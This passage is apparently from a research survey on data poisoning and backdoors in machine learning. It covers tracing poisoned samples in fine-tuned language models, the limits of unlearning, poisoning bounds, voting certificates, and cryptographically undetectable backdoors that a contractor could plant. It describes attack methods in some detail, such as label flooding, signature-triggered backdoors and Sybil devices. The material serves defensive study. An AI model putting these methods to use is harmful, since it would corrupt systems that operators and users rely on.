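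Li and colleagues attribute this partly to the difficulty of estimating H for such large models. Their more basic objection is that influence functions measure changes in a model's parameters, which don't necessarily correspond to changes in its output.

Li and colleagues had more success comparing the model's internal representations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. A training example becomes a suspect if it produces numbers similar to those for the harmful answer. With 8% harmful examples, this method ranked a harmful one first at least 96% of the time. Finding all of them was harder. When the researchers took as many suspects as there were harmful examples, they caught 51% of them with Llama 2 and 16% with Mistral. For backdoors with a single trigger, they caught at least 98% with both models.

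*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) reports similarly good results for backdoors. In a fine-tuning set of 5,000 examples, 5% contained the trigger "TY" and an answer with altered sentiment. A method that combines representations with gradients, which measure how a model's error responds to small changes, found the polluted examples with nearly 100% precision. Methods using ordinary gradients did poorly because the clean and polluted examples were so alike. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) applies tracing to programming assistants. Its tool, CodeTracer, builds a fingerprint of a malicious code suggestion and uses it to look for the fine-tuning examples responsible.

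This research gives an honest administrator reason for optimism about fine-tuning. But Li and colleagues' study and *Where Did It Go Wrong?* each used at most a few thousand examples and started from a prompt that already produced the bad behaviour. A language model's initial training text is vastly larger, and with a backdoor, the administrator may not have seen any bad behaviour yet.

### Whether deleting the samples repairs the model

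An administrator who has found every polluted sample can delete them all and retrain the model from scratch, which removes their influence completely. Retraining a large neural network may take too much computation, so researchers have developed approximate unlearning methods that adjust the existing model instead.

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight unlearning methods using the complete list of polluted samples. They applied the methods to image classifiers and language models that had been poisoned to lower general accuracy, change the output on particular inputs, or add backdoors. No method removed the effects of all the attacks, even with a fairly generous computing budget. A method that worked on one task could fail on another.

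They also devised a sensitive test for leftover traces. They added random noise ξ, too faint to see, to some training images and kept a record of it. After unlearning, they calculated the following for each image:

I = ⟨g, ξ⟩ / (ε‖g‖)

In this formula, g measures how the model's error changes with small changes to the original image, and ε is the strength of the noise. If the model has never trained on the noise, g is independent of ξ, and the values of I average zero. An average above zero shows that some of the noise's influence remains. Because the noise hardly affects accuracy, a model that retains a trace of it may still behave normally. The harmful attacks are better evidence that repair can fail in ways users would notice.

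Pawelczyk and colleagues concluded that current methods offer limited benefit over retraining. *MUBox* (2025), an evaluation of unlearning methods on image classifiers, supports this conclusion. It also assumes that the model's owner knows all the polluted samples. The methods' success varied greatly with the type and setting of the attack. One method kept the classifier accurate when unlearning 2,500 mislabelled images but not 5,000.

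### When some polluted samples remain

In practice the administrator is unlikely to find every polluted sample, and then even retraining can fail. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* tested this with a backdoor in a classifier of small photographs. The attacker added a few white pixels to the corner of 500 training images, 1% of the total, and labelled them all as the same class. The researchers then retrained the classifier without the polluted images they had identified. If they had identified fewer than 80%, retraining brought no improvement, because the 100 or more that remained were enough to plant the backdoor again.

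This could be a serious problem for a search like KARMA's, which relies on accuracy rising as it removes more of a polluted group. With a backdoor like this one, accuracy on images containing the trigger would stay flat until most of the group had been removed. A small chance dip could then make it look as if accuracy had peaked, ending the search early. Cao and colleagues did not test KARMA on neural networks, so this remains a prediction.

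Mislabelling behaved differently in another experiment, in which the researchers swapped the labels on half of the training images of cats and dogs. Retraining improved the classifier steadily as they identified more of the swapped images. An administrator who finds half of the mislabelled samples can therefore expect some benefit, whereas finding half of a backdoor's samples may bring none.

One unlearning method, selective synaptic dampening, removed the backdoor when the researchers had identified only 10% of the polluted images. It shrinks parameters that matter far more to the known polluted samples than to the rest of the data. For the backdoor, a few parameters stood out clearly, and the highest were around 800 times as important to the polluted samples as to the rest. The confusion between cats and dogs was spread over many parameters, with every ratio below 200, and dampening did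 not correct it. Removing the backdoor also lowered the classifier's accuracy on ordinary images by about nine percentage points.

The version of the method in *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%, also with only some of the polluted samples known.

These results depend on how the administrator compiled her partial list. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* assumes that she checked a random portion of the training data, so the polluted samples she knows about are typical of the rest. It explicitly excludes lists that start from users' complaints, as KARMA's do. Complaints reflect what users notice, so they may lead to one attacker's samples and miss another's entirely.

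Deletion can also be part of an attack. *Hidden Poison*, by Di, Douglas and colleagues, describes an attacker who plants samples that do almost no harm together, then asks the operator to delete some of them, which makes the rest harmful.

### Models without their training data

All these repairs require the training data. A company that downloads a fine-tuned language model often doesn't have it, and a malicious supplier might have deleted it. The company can still look for signs of poisoning in the model's behaviour. *ToxScreen* (2026) examines the hardest case, in which the auditor has neither the training data nor a clean version of the model for comparison. Some poisoned models in its tests gave unusual results on measures of truthfulness, and some became easier to prompt into breaking their safety rules.

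*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) assumes the auditor has one advantage, access to the original model before fine-tuning. It studies attacks that make a model insert chosen content whenever it performs a certain task, such as mentioning Guatemala in every poem. The method compares the original and fine-tuned models on 141 tasks and selects the three tasks where their predictions differ most. It then looks for words that recur in the fine-tuned model's answers but never appear in the original's.

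In their main experiment, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned 108 models on 1,000 ordinary examples and 10 to 50 polluted ones. The method identified the right task for 56 of them. Many of the others had hardly learned the planted behaviour. Among the 53 models that produced the planted content in at least 60% of their answers, the method identified the right task for 45. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models. However, when Sun and colleagues left the poisoned task off the list of 141 tasks, the method classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean.

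An audit like this can identify a task and a suspicious word, but not the polluted samples. An administrator with the training data could search it for "Guatemala" and start the repair with the matching samples. A customer without the data can reject the model or ask the supplier to fix it.

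## What an attacker gains with no limit on polluted samples, and the case for setting one

Cao and colleagues let the attacker pollute any number of training samples. Many researchers think this gives the attacker too much power. They want to prove that a trained system will make few errors whatever the attacker does, and such proofs usually assume a limit on the attacker's share of the data.

Kearns and Li set such a limit in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*. In their model, each training sample is honest with probability 1 − η. Otherwise the attacker chooses it, knowing the correct rule, the distribution of examples and the current state of the learning algorithm. Kearns and Li consider only values of η below 1/2, because at 1/2 no algorithm can learn.

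### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose the attacker supplies half of a spam filter's training samples. Let f be a rule that sorts every message into spam or ham, and let g be the opposite rule, which gives the other answer every time. There are two possible worlds:

- In world A, f is correct. Honest contributors label messages by f, and the attacker labels messages by g.
- In world B, g is correct. Honest contributors label messages by g, and the attacker labels messages by f.

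If the attacker picks the same kinds of message as everyone else, the training data look the same in both worlds. Each sample is an ordinary message whose label is as likely to be "spam" as "ham", and collecting more samples doesn't help tell the worlds apart. The learning algorithm therefore produces the same filter in both worlds (or, if it makes random choices, each possible filter with the same probability).

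On any given message, that filter agrees with exactly one of the two rules, so

error in world A + error in world B = 1

A filter that misclassifies 20% of mail in world A misclassifies 80% in world B. Any filter is therefore wrong at least half the time in at least one of the worlds, which is no better than random guessing.

An attacker who supplies more than half of the data can do even more damage. If they supply 70% of the samples in world A, then 70% of the labels follow g. World B would produce the same data if 70% of its samples were honest. An algorithm that outputs the majority label would be correct in world B but get every label wrong in world A.

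The proof assumes that the algorithm has no other way to choose between f and g. Anyone who builds a spam filter knows something about spam, and one fact may be enough to rule out the possibility that every label is reversed. But people disagree about particular kinds of mail, such as newsletters, and the proof's argument still applies there.

### How the damage grows with the attacker's share

Suppose the two rules differ only on newsletters, which make up a share ε of honest mail. The attacker sends nothing but newsletters with the wrong label. Wrongly labelled newsletters are as common as correctly labelled ones when

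η = (1 − η)ε, which gives η = ε/(1 + ε)

If newsletters are 10% of honest mail, the attacker needs about 9.1% of the training data. A filter that treats all newsletters alike will then get all of them wrong in one of the two worlds. Kearns and Li's limit on the attacker's share rests on this reasoning, and *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) gives a recent version of the proof. The same reasoning gives the lowest error that a filter with fixed answers can guarantee when the attacker's share is η, which is about η/(1 − η) according to Blanc's *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026).

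A filter can halve this worst case by answering at random when the evidence is balanced. If it tosses a coin for each newsletter, it gets half of them wrong in either world, instead of getting all of them wrong in one world. Blanc proved that, in general, an algorithm can get as close as desired to this halved error with a reasonable number of samples.

| Attacker's share of the data | Lowest guaranteed error, fixed answers | Lowest guaranteed error, random answers allowed |
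|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 11.1% | 5.6% |
| 30% | 42.9% | 21.4% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% |

These figures are for the hardest possible combination of rules and mail. KARMA's repaired filters did far better at a poisoning rate of 30%, but they faced simpler attacks and had a correctly labeled oracle set to help them.

Blanc also considered a stronger attacker, who sees all the honest samples and chooses which to replace. The lowest error the algorithm can guarantee is then 1.5η. This falls to η if the algorithm also has a large enough sample of trustworthy messages, even without labels, or if the attacker can change only labels, like Cao and colleagues' crowd workers. With 10% of the data corrupted, the guaranteed error would be 10% instead of 15%, even if the administrator had checked no labels.

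### Flooding one class

The honeypot attacker can add any number of samples, but all of them enter the training set labeled as spam.

Suppose a filter has trained on 1,000 spam and 1,000 legitimate emails. The word "invoice" appears in 10 of the spam emails and 200 of the legitimate ones. The filter assumes that spam and legitimate mail are equally common, and keeps this assumption however many samples of each it receives. If s is the share of spam containing a word and h is the share of legitimate mail containing it, the probability that a message with the word is spam is

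s/(s + h)

For "invoice", this is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.20), or about 4.8%. The attacker now sends the honeypot n messages containing "invoice". The word becomes equally common in both classes when

(10 + n)/(1,000 + n) = 200/1,000

The solution is n = 237.5, so 238 messages, or 10.6% of the enlarged training set, are enough to make the rates practically equal. Adding more would make the word evidence of spam.

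| Injected messages | Share of spam containing "invoice" | Probability of spam |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 4.8% |
| 238 | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| 1,000 | 50.5% | 71.6% |
| 9,000 | 90.1% | 81.8% |

The probability cannot exceed 83.3%, because the attacker cannot remove the word from the 200 legitimate emails. This cap gives little protection to a business that sends invoices, because a filter that treats words as independent evidence multiplies the odds from each word. At the limit, each word that is equally common in legitimate mail contributes odds of 5 to 1, so two such words give odds of 25 to 1, or a 96% probability of spam.

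With no limit, the attacker can also make a word common in spam look harmless. Suppose "lottery" appears in 300 of the 1,000 spam emails and 2 of the legitimate ones, so a message containing it is 99.3% likely to be spam. The attacker floods the honeypot with messages that do not mention lotteries. After 149,000 of them, only 0.2% of the spam contains the word, the same as for legitimate mail, and "lottery" is no longer evidence of spam. If the attacker could supply at most 30% of the training set, they could add only 857 messages, which would lower the probability to no less than 98.8%. An administrator would probably notice a training set 75 times its usual size, but the threat model does not limit how many messages the attacker can add.

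The honeypot scenario is also an exception to the claim that no guarantee is possible without a limit. The attacker cannot alter the legitimate mail, so a filter that learned only from that mail, and accepted only messages resembling it, would be unaffected by any number of injected messages. Kearns and Li study algorithms that learn from one class in this way. Such a filter might block a lot of unusual but legitimate mail, so few people would want to use it, but it shows that restricting where an attacker can add data can sometimes replace restricting how much they add. This defence does not work in the mislabelling scenario because crowd workers label both classes.

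### Why a limit on numbers may not be enough

In some systems, an attacker needs only one polluted sample to control what the model learns. *The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) examines linear and logistic regression, two standard methods that learn a weight for each input feature. During training, every sample pulls the weights in some direction, and training ends when the pulls cancel out. An attacker can choose any set of weights, calculate how strongly the honest samples would pull away from it, and write one sample that pulls equally hard the other way. Training then ends at the attacker's weights.

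This attack may need a sample with absurdly large feature values, which a system can refuse. A common defence limits how hard any one sample can pull. Hoang proved that this is still not enough for a large model. If there are H honest and P polluted samples, and the number of weights D is at least

169H²/P²

the attacker can again choose the weights at which training would stop. With 100 honest samples for every polluted one, this happens at about 1.7 million weights.

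In a model with many weights, a typical honest sample pulls mostly in directions that have little to do with the correct answer. An attacker can aim every polluted sample in exactly the direction they want, which makes each one about √D times as influential as an honest sample. An attacker who can change only labels lacks this advantage, so crowd workers should be much less dangerous to such a model than attackers who write their own samples.

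Hoang's theorem applies to simple models and honest data spread evenly in all directions, and real data are rarely so even. It also proves only that training would stay at the attacker's weights if it reached them. But it gives a good reason to doubt that one poisoning rate, such as 1%, could be a safe limit for every system.

### Certificates

Some defences give a guarantee for each prediction instead of guaranteeing a low average error. A certificate proves that a particular prediction cannot change unless the attacker pollutes more than a stated number of samples. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced a method that produces certificates by voting.

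The administrator divides the training data into many parts and trains a separate model on each. Each sample is assigned to a part by a hash function, a fixed formula that turns the sample into a number. The number depends only on that sample, so an attacker who adds one cannot move any others to a different part. The models all vote on how to classify a new message. Adding or removing one training sample affects only one part, and therefore at most one vote.

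Suppose 230 models vote on an email, 180 for spam and 50 for legitimate. Each changed vote takes one from the winner and gives one to the runner-up, reducing the lead of 130 by two. The number of added or removed samples that the result can withstand is

(winner's votes − runner-up's votes − t)/2, rounded down

where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. The answer is 65 if spam wins ties, because 65 changes would leave the vote at 115 to 115. If legitimate mail wins ties, it is 64. Altering an existing sample counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, since the altered version may join a different part. The same vote therefore withstands only 32 alterations.

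If the attacker can change only labels, the administrator can do better. Levine and Feizi's second method assigns each sample to a part without considering its label, so changing a label affects one vote. Each model can also learn from the content of the whole training set, though it sees the labels only in its own part. On three collections of images, the two methods certified at least half of the test images against the following attacks:

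| Images | Samples added or removed | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Over 500 | Over 600 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 9 | Over 300 |
| German traffic signs | 20 | 176 |

The 600 labels were 1% of the digits' training set, while nine photographs are only 0.018% of CIFAR-10's 50,000. Dividing the data into more parts produces more voting models but leaves less training data for each, and photographs are harder to recognise than digits.

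*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) makes better use of the data by letting several voters share each sample, but there may not be much room for further improvement. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if an accurate prediction requires n clean samples, a training set of N samples can tolerate a number of polluted ones proportional to N/n. If the conjecture holds, voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided the individual models learn as efficiently as possible.

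*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that certificates of this kind also cover backdoors. This requires the trigger to be harmless to a model trained on clean data, because a certificate limits only what the attacker can achieve through training.

A certificate lets the administrator reason about data that may already be polluted. If the models vote 180 to 50 for spam and the attacker added at most 64 samples, the result would have been the same without those samples. The certificate does not show that the prediction is correct, because the 180 models may all be wrong for some ordinary reason.

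Voting cannot help against an attacker who can add unlimited polluted samples. Even if all 230 models agree, the certificate covers at most 115 added samples. The calculation assumes that one polluted sample can control an entire model, so the number needed to change the result may be much larger, but no certificate based on this vote can prove it.

### Certificates since 2025

Some recent research tries to close the gap between what an attacker can do and what a certificate can prove. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) distinguish between sound and complete certification methods. A method is sound if it never certifies a prediction the attacker could change, and complete if it certifies every prediction the attacker could not change. Deep Partition Aggregation is sound but not complete.

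Sosnin and colleagues achieved both by writing the pollution, every step of training and the final test as one large optimisation problem. Solving it gives the most damaging attack possible, without estimation. But the calculation is so demanding that they obtained exact results only for small linear models, and each result holds only for a particular starting point and order of training samples. The attacker knows all of this and may replace up to n samples with almost anything.

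*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) considers systems that keep learning after release, such as language models trained on users' feedback. The attacker watches the model change and chooses each polluted sample accordingly, whereas earlier certificates mostly assumed that the attacker corrupts the data once, before training. The paper calculates limits on the long-run damage for two simple tasks, estimating an average and classifying data with a linear model.

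They also had to limit the attacker in two ways. Each new sample is polluted with a fixed probability, and the attacker must choose each polluted sample from a permitted set. To see why both limits matter, suppose a system estimates an average by moving its estimate slightly towards each new sample. The honest samples average 0, and the largest permitted value is 10. An attacker who controls 5% of the samples and always sends 10 shifts the estimate's long-run average to 0.5. With 90% of the samples, they shift it to 9. If the permitted values had no maximum, the attacker could shift it as far as they liked even with 5%.

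Both methods protect against attackers who know more and react faster than those in earlier work, but they still assume a limit on how much data the attacker controls.

### How verified samples separate the two worlds

An administrator who can verify a few samples can answer the two-worlds argument. She cannot tell which world she is in from the training data alone, but if f and g disagree on every message, one message whose label she knows to be correct is enough.

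If the rules differ only on newsletters, the administrator needs to verify a newsletter. When newsletters are 10% of honest mail, a random sample of 30 messages has a 96% chance of including at least one. For a type of mail that makes up only 0.1%, she would need about 3,000 messages for a similar chance. Complaints can help her find such mail sooner because users tend to report what the filter gets wrong. In this respect, KARMA's oracle set is more useful than a random sample of the same size.

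Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) developed a general theory of this situation in *Learning from Untrusted Data*. They assume that a share α of the data is unpolluted and make no assumptions about the rest. When α is half or less, an algorithm may not be able to find the right answer, but it can often produce a short list of candidates that includes a good one. It can then use a few verified samples to identify the good candidate.

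The list of possible answers can be short because polluted samples either resemble honest ones, and so cannot bias the result very much, or differ greatly from them and form a separate group. The algorithm can treat each group as a possible answer. If 10% of the data is honest, the data can contain at most ten separate groups of that size. Charikar and colleagues expect that choosing among m candidates requires a number of verified samples proportional to log(m), so going from 10 candidates to 100 only doubles the number.

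A honeypot attacker who adds 90,000 polluted messages to 10,000 honest ones leaves α at 10%. According to the two-worlds argument, nothing can be learned from such data alone. With verified samples, the 10,000 honest messages may become useful again if they have enough structure for the algorithm to recognise them as a group.

Estimates still become less accurate as the honest share of the data, α, falls. When Charikar and colleagues used their method to estimate an average, the bound on the error grew roughly in proportion to 1/√α, so it is about five times as large with 1% honest data as with 25%. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that earlier methods produced lists of rather inaccurate candidates, and verified samples can only help identify the best of them. How best to combine a little trusted data with a lot of untrusted data remains an open question.

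Some of the untrusted data must also be genuine. Charikar and colleagues point out that untrusted data cannot reduce the need for trusted data if one assumes nothing about the untrusted data. If the attacker supplies all of the untrusted data, the administrator can learn only from her verified samples. Allowing the attacker an "arbitrary number" of polluted samples is therefore too generous if that includes 100% of the untrusted data, but the attacker's share does not have to stay below half.

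### What the administrator has to check

Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, applied the same idea to a problem close to Cao and colleagues' mislabelling scenario. A manager asks many workers to rate the quality of a large number of items. Only a share α of the workers is reliable, and the others may work together to deceive her. She rates a few items herself.

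Without the manager's ratings, a dishonest majority of workers could defeat any method by copying the reliable workers' pattern of ratings but applying it to the wrong items. Two or more groups would then look equally consistent. The manager's ratings show which group agrees with her.

Steinhardt and colleagues' algorithm looks for large groups of workers whose ratings follow a similar pattern. If 20% of workers are reliable, at most five separate groups can be as large as the reliable one. The manager compares the groups' ratings with her own on a few randomly chosen items and keeps the ratings that agree best.

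The number of items she must rate grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, where α is the reliable share of workers, and not with the size of the collection. A larger dishonest majority therefore hardly adds to her work. The workers do most of the extra work. In Steinhardt and colleagues' guarantee, the number of ratings per worker is proportional to 1/α³, so it rises eightfold when the reliable share halves. KARMA's administrator, however, inspects the suspected samples and has more to read as the attacker pollutes more.

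These results explain why Cao and colleagues can set no limit on polluted samples if they also assume that the administrator is trustworthy. As the honest share of the training data shrinks, the algorithm depends more on the samples she has verified. If she labels them dishonestly, she can make the algorithm choose any candidate on the list.

Occasional mistakes are much less dangerous. Suppose the administrator must choose between two opposite rules and labels each message correctly 90% of the time. If she checks five messages and follows the majority, she chooses the right rule 99% of the time, assuming her mistakes are independent. Steinhardt and colleagues also allow for some random error in the manager's ratings.

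However, neither theory applies directly to KARMA. Charikar and colleagues require verified samples drawn from the same source as the honest data, and in Steinhardt and colleagues' work, the manager chooses items at random. KARMA's oracle set comes mostly from complaints, which may miss some kinds of error entirely. The administrator could reduce this problem by also verifying some randomly chosen mail.

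### Measuring an attack by time

An administrator often cannot know how many samples an attacker might add. One person can post more web pages or pretend to be many users at little extra cost. Wang and Feizi, in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, proposed in 2023 to measure an attack by time instead. They place no limit on the number of polluted samples and define two quantities:

earliness = end of data collection − date of first polluted sample + 1

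duration = date of last polluted sample − date of first polluted sample + 1

Suppose the administrator collects data until December, and the polluted samples date from October and November. The attack then has an earliness of three months and a duration of two.

A sample's date might be when a user created the data, when a website published it, or when the administrator first received it. The attacker cannot set this date directly. They can choose when to send a polluted sample, or block an honest one and submit it later, but they cannot make a new sample look a year old.

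Wang and Feizi's defence, temporal aggregation, trains a new model each month and classifies by a vote of the most recent ones. In the simplest version, each model is trained on one month of data. Suppose 24 monthly models vote on an email, 17 for spam and 7 for legitimate. An attacker who started four months ago can affect at most four models, even by sending a million messages a day. If all four switch from spam to legitimate, the vote becomes 13 to 11, and the email is still classified as spam.

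Wang and Feizi tested the method on the task of sorting 191,939 HuffPost headlines, published between 2012 and 2017, into 41 categories. With 24 monthly models, the method certified a sizeable share of the test headlines against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier or lasted up to 6 to 9 months. Accuracy was modest to begin with, as a single model trained on the latest month of headlines chose the right category 54% of the time.

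Relying on older data can make a system less accurate when its subject changes. For world news, a model trained on the latest month was right 59% of the time, compared with 26% for one trained on the latest twelve months. For headlines about college, the longer period raised accuracy from 42% to 57%. Spam also changes over time, so keeping a filter's voters up to date may mean giving up some protection against long attacks.

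Bose and colleagues point out that Wang and Feizi's attacker does not react to the model as it learns. But the guarantee covers any change to the data from the affected months, so an attacker who does react still cannot alter the votes of older models, as long as the honest data would have been the same.

A patient attacker is a greater problem, because someone who has polluted the data every month for more than a year can control most of the 24 models. The method also depends on the administrator to record the dates correctly and protect the records, since anyone who broke into her database could change them.

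But even an attack that eventually succeeds takes longer with a limit. Wang and Feizi suggest that this delay would leave more time to use tools that find polluted samples after an error appears. In the example above, the attacker needs at least five months to change the result. If the first polluted models make mistakes on other mail, users may complain, and the administrator may be able to trace the samples before the attacker has won enough votes.

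## The case against assuming a trustworthy administrator

The administrator verifies the oracle set, trains the models that vote and keeps the records of when data arrived. Cao and colleagues leave a malicious administrator out of their threat model. The best reason to exclude one is that no defence she runs herself could stop her.

A critic can object that a dishonest administrator would mostly harm people who depend on the system without running it. For example, a bank that buys a model from another company wants to know what it can check for itself, and assuming the seller is honest does not help it find out.

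### Paying someone else to train the model

Many organisations lack the computers or the expertise to train a large model, so they pay a contractor, who becomes the administrator for the training stage. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, describe an arrangement in which the customer sends the contractor the training data and a description of the model it wants. The customer then tests the finished model's accuracy on data the contractor has never seen, but a model with a backdoor can pass this test.

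*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that outsources a program for deciding on loans. The contractor builds it so that a tiny change to an application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, turns a refusal into an approval. The contractor then sells the secret to applicants. If one ordinary application in a million happened to trigger the backdoor, a test on 10,000 applications would have only about a 1% chance of including one.

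### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that in some cases neither running more tests nor examining the model's parameters would help the bank detect a backdoor. They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient program can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing.

One of their methods uses digital signatures. The sender of a message computes a signature with a secret key, and anyone can check it with a public key. The contractor adds a component to the finished model that treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the component overrides the model's answer. Ordinary applications practically never contain a valid signature, so the model behaves normally on them, but the contractor can sign any application. Nobody else can find an input that triggers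 the backdoor without forging a signature.

This works for any model. It assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. However, an expert who examined the model's internals might recognise the component that checks signatures, and so learn that the model had a backdoor, though not how to trigger it.

Another method hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the parameters and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a technique that computes many random waves from the input and learns how much weight to give each one. The prediction is the sign of

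w₁cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + w_m cos(2π(g_m·x + b_m))

Here x is the input, written as a list of numbers. The values of g and b are random, and training sets only the weights w. The contractor picks a secret list of numbers k, then chooses each g so that g·k is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input shifts every wave by about half a cycle. Since cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt), every term changes sign, and so does the prediction.

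The values of g look like ordinary random numbers to anyone without k. Telling them apart from honestly generated ones would require solving a problem called continuous learning with errors. Researchers have shown that this is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these lattice problems are hard even for quantum computers. Nobody has proved it, but much of modern cryptography relies on the same belief.

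The contractor in this attack can use clean data and run the agreed training program faithfully, cheating only in the choice of random numbers. KARMA would have nothing to delete, because there are no polluted samples. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the backdoor with ordinary numerical software and found no detectable difference between their backdoored and clean models.

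### How far the proofs reach

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the proofs about fully visible models apply only to a single layer of random weights from a known distribution. Most modern networks have many layers and adjust all of them during training, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor in the random starting values would survive such training. The signature backdoor is more durable, because they showed how to rewrite any network so that further training by gradient descent, the standard method, leaves the network unchanged.

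The random-feature backdoor also has a practical weakness. Anyone who sees an application before and after the contractor's change can subtract the first from the second to get k, which works on every other application too.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, raise the more basic objection that an outsider can mislead this kind of model at least as effectively without the key, so the contractor gains no special power from having it. Their own construction, which works for deep networks, does give the trainer such a power. The trainer can change an input a lot while barely changing the output, which no efficient outsider can do under standard cryptographic assumptions. For example, a trainer might alter a picture heavily and still have a recognition system treat it as nearly the same picture.

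Even an auditor with unlimited computing power could hardly tell these backdoored networks from ones without a backdoor, and the difference shrinks as the first layer compresses its input more. This holds only if the first layer is a fixed random matrix and the remaining layers keep changes in output roughly in proportion to changes in input, and many networks in use satisfy neither condition.

Language models are harder still to backdoor undetectably. According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, a method that covers language models relies on a form of program obfuscation that remains impractical. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes another method for planting a backdoor that no efficient outsider can trigger, even with full access to the model, but this method does not fully hide the backdoor's presence. Nobody has yet shown a practical way to put a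 provably undetectable backdoor into a typical language model. A dishonest contractor may not need one, since a customer who only measures accuracy can miss much cruder backdoors.

### What a trainer can hide and a poisoner cannot

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a strong reason to doubt that an outside attacker could plant backdoors through the data that are as well hidden as an administrator's. A defender of the three-party threat model might otherwise argue that little is lost by leaving out the administrator as a possible attacker.

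Kaneko considers an attacker who can influence the model only through the labels of the training samples, as Cao and colleagues' crowd workers do. The attacker has a secret rule for which inputs should trigger the backdoor, and labels samples according to it. If the training program can learn the rule from, say, 500 labelled samples, a defender who has 500 examples labelled by the same rule can run the same program and learn it too. If the rule is too hard for any efficient program to learn from examples, the attacker can't teach it to the model.

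Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules that each depended on a secret key. When the key was a single position in the text, the attacker's success and the defender's rose together. When learning the rule meant solving a hard cryptographic problem, neither did better than chance.

The argument applies only if the defender has examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and an administrator who has noticed nothing wrong won't have any. It also doesn't cover attackers who tailor the content of their samples to a secret key, which may include the honeypot attacker. But the established ways of hiding a backdoor behind cryptography use the random numbers or the parameters, which only the administrator controls in the three-party model. Assuming she is trustworthy therefore excludes some of the attacks that are hardest to find.

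### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A customer that can't detect a backdoor may still be able to remove it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to handwashing, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

They illustrate the idea with a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. Suppose it works with remainders after division by 100, and a user wants 20 + 30. The user picks a random number, such as 47, and asks for 20 + 47, which is 67, and 30 − 47, which is 83 because the program adds 100 to negative results. The user then asks for 67 + 83 and gets 50, the remainder of 150. All three answers are correct about 61% of the time, so if the user repeats the process with other random numbers, the most common result is very probably right. The user never finds out which inputs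 the program gets wrong.

A similar trick works on a prediction model if the true answers lie close to a straight line. Suppose the correct output is 3x + 2, but the contractor has made the model return 500 when x is 10. The customer instead asks about two random points, perhaps 2 and 5, and gets 8 and 17. The line through those points gives the correct answer, 32, at x = 10. The contractor can corrupt only a small share of inputs without spoiling the model's accuracy, so random points will usually be clean. The customer repeats this several times and takes the median.

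The proofs cover true answers that are close to linear functions, polynomials, or certain simple yes-or-no rules such as shallow decision trees. Nobody has such a formula for spam, and a customer who had one would have less need to hire a contractor. In the basic linear method, small errors in the model's answers can also grow in proportion to the number of input features.

In the 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues also analysed a defence that adds random noise to each input and averages the model's answers. The defence works if the customer knows roughly how much an input must change to trigger the backdoor. But a contractor who knows how much noise the customer will add can design a backdoor that needs a larger change.

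### A server that misbehaves only occasionally

In federated learning, a server operator who cheated in every round would risk ruining the model and getting caught. *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy* (Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2023) studies an "occasionally malicious" operator, who follows the procedure in most rounds and abuses it in a few.

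The attack violates participants' privacy by defeating secure aggregation, a cryptographic procedure that lets the server see only the average of the participants' updates. The operator fills a round with one real participant and many Sybil devices, which appear to belong to different people but are all controlled by the operator. If 99 Sybil devices each send an update of zero and the average is 0.03, the real participant must have sent 3. The operator can then work out some of that person's private data from the update, especially after adjusting the shared model so that the update reveals more.

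Boenisch and colleagues did not study poisoning, but an operator needs the same powers to poison a model: setting the shared model's parameters, choosing who takes part, and adding new devices. An audit of a few rounds might easily miss the attack. If the operator cheats in 2 rounds out of 1,000 and an auditor checks 50 at random, the auditor has about a 10% chance of checking at least one of those 2. Even then, the auditor might see nothing wrong, because the procedure allows every step the operator takes.

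Adding that many devices is realistic. Boenisch and colleagues cite an experiment in which Google researchers put 189 Sybil devices into the system that trains Google's keyboard and had them take part alongside real users. They also argue that a few employees might conspire even if the company itself is honest, since in many firms two or three people can approve a change to the code.

### When an honest administrator mislabels the oracle set

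How much an honest administrator's labelling mistakes matter depends on which messages she gets wrong.

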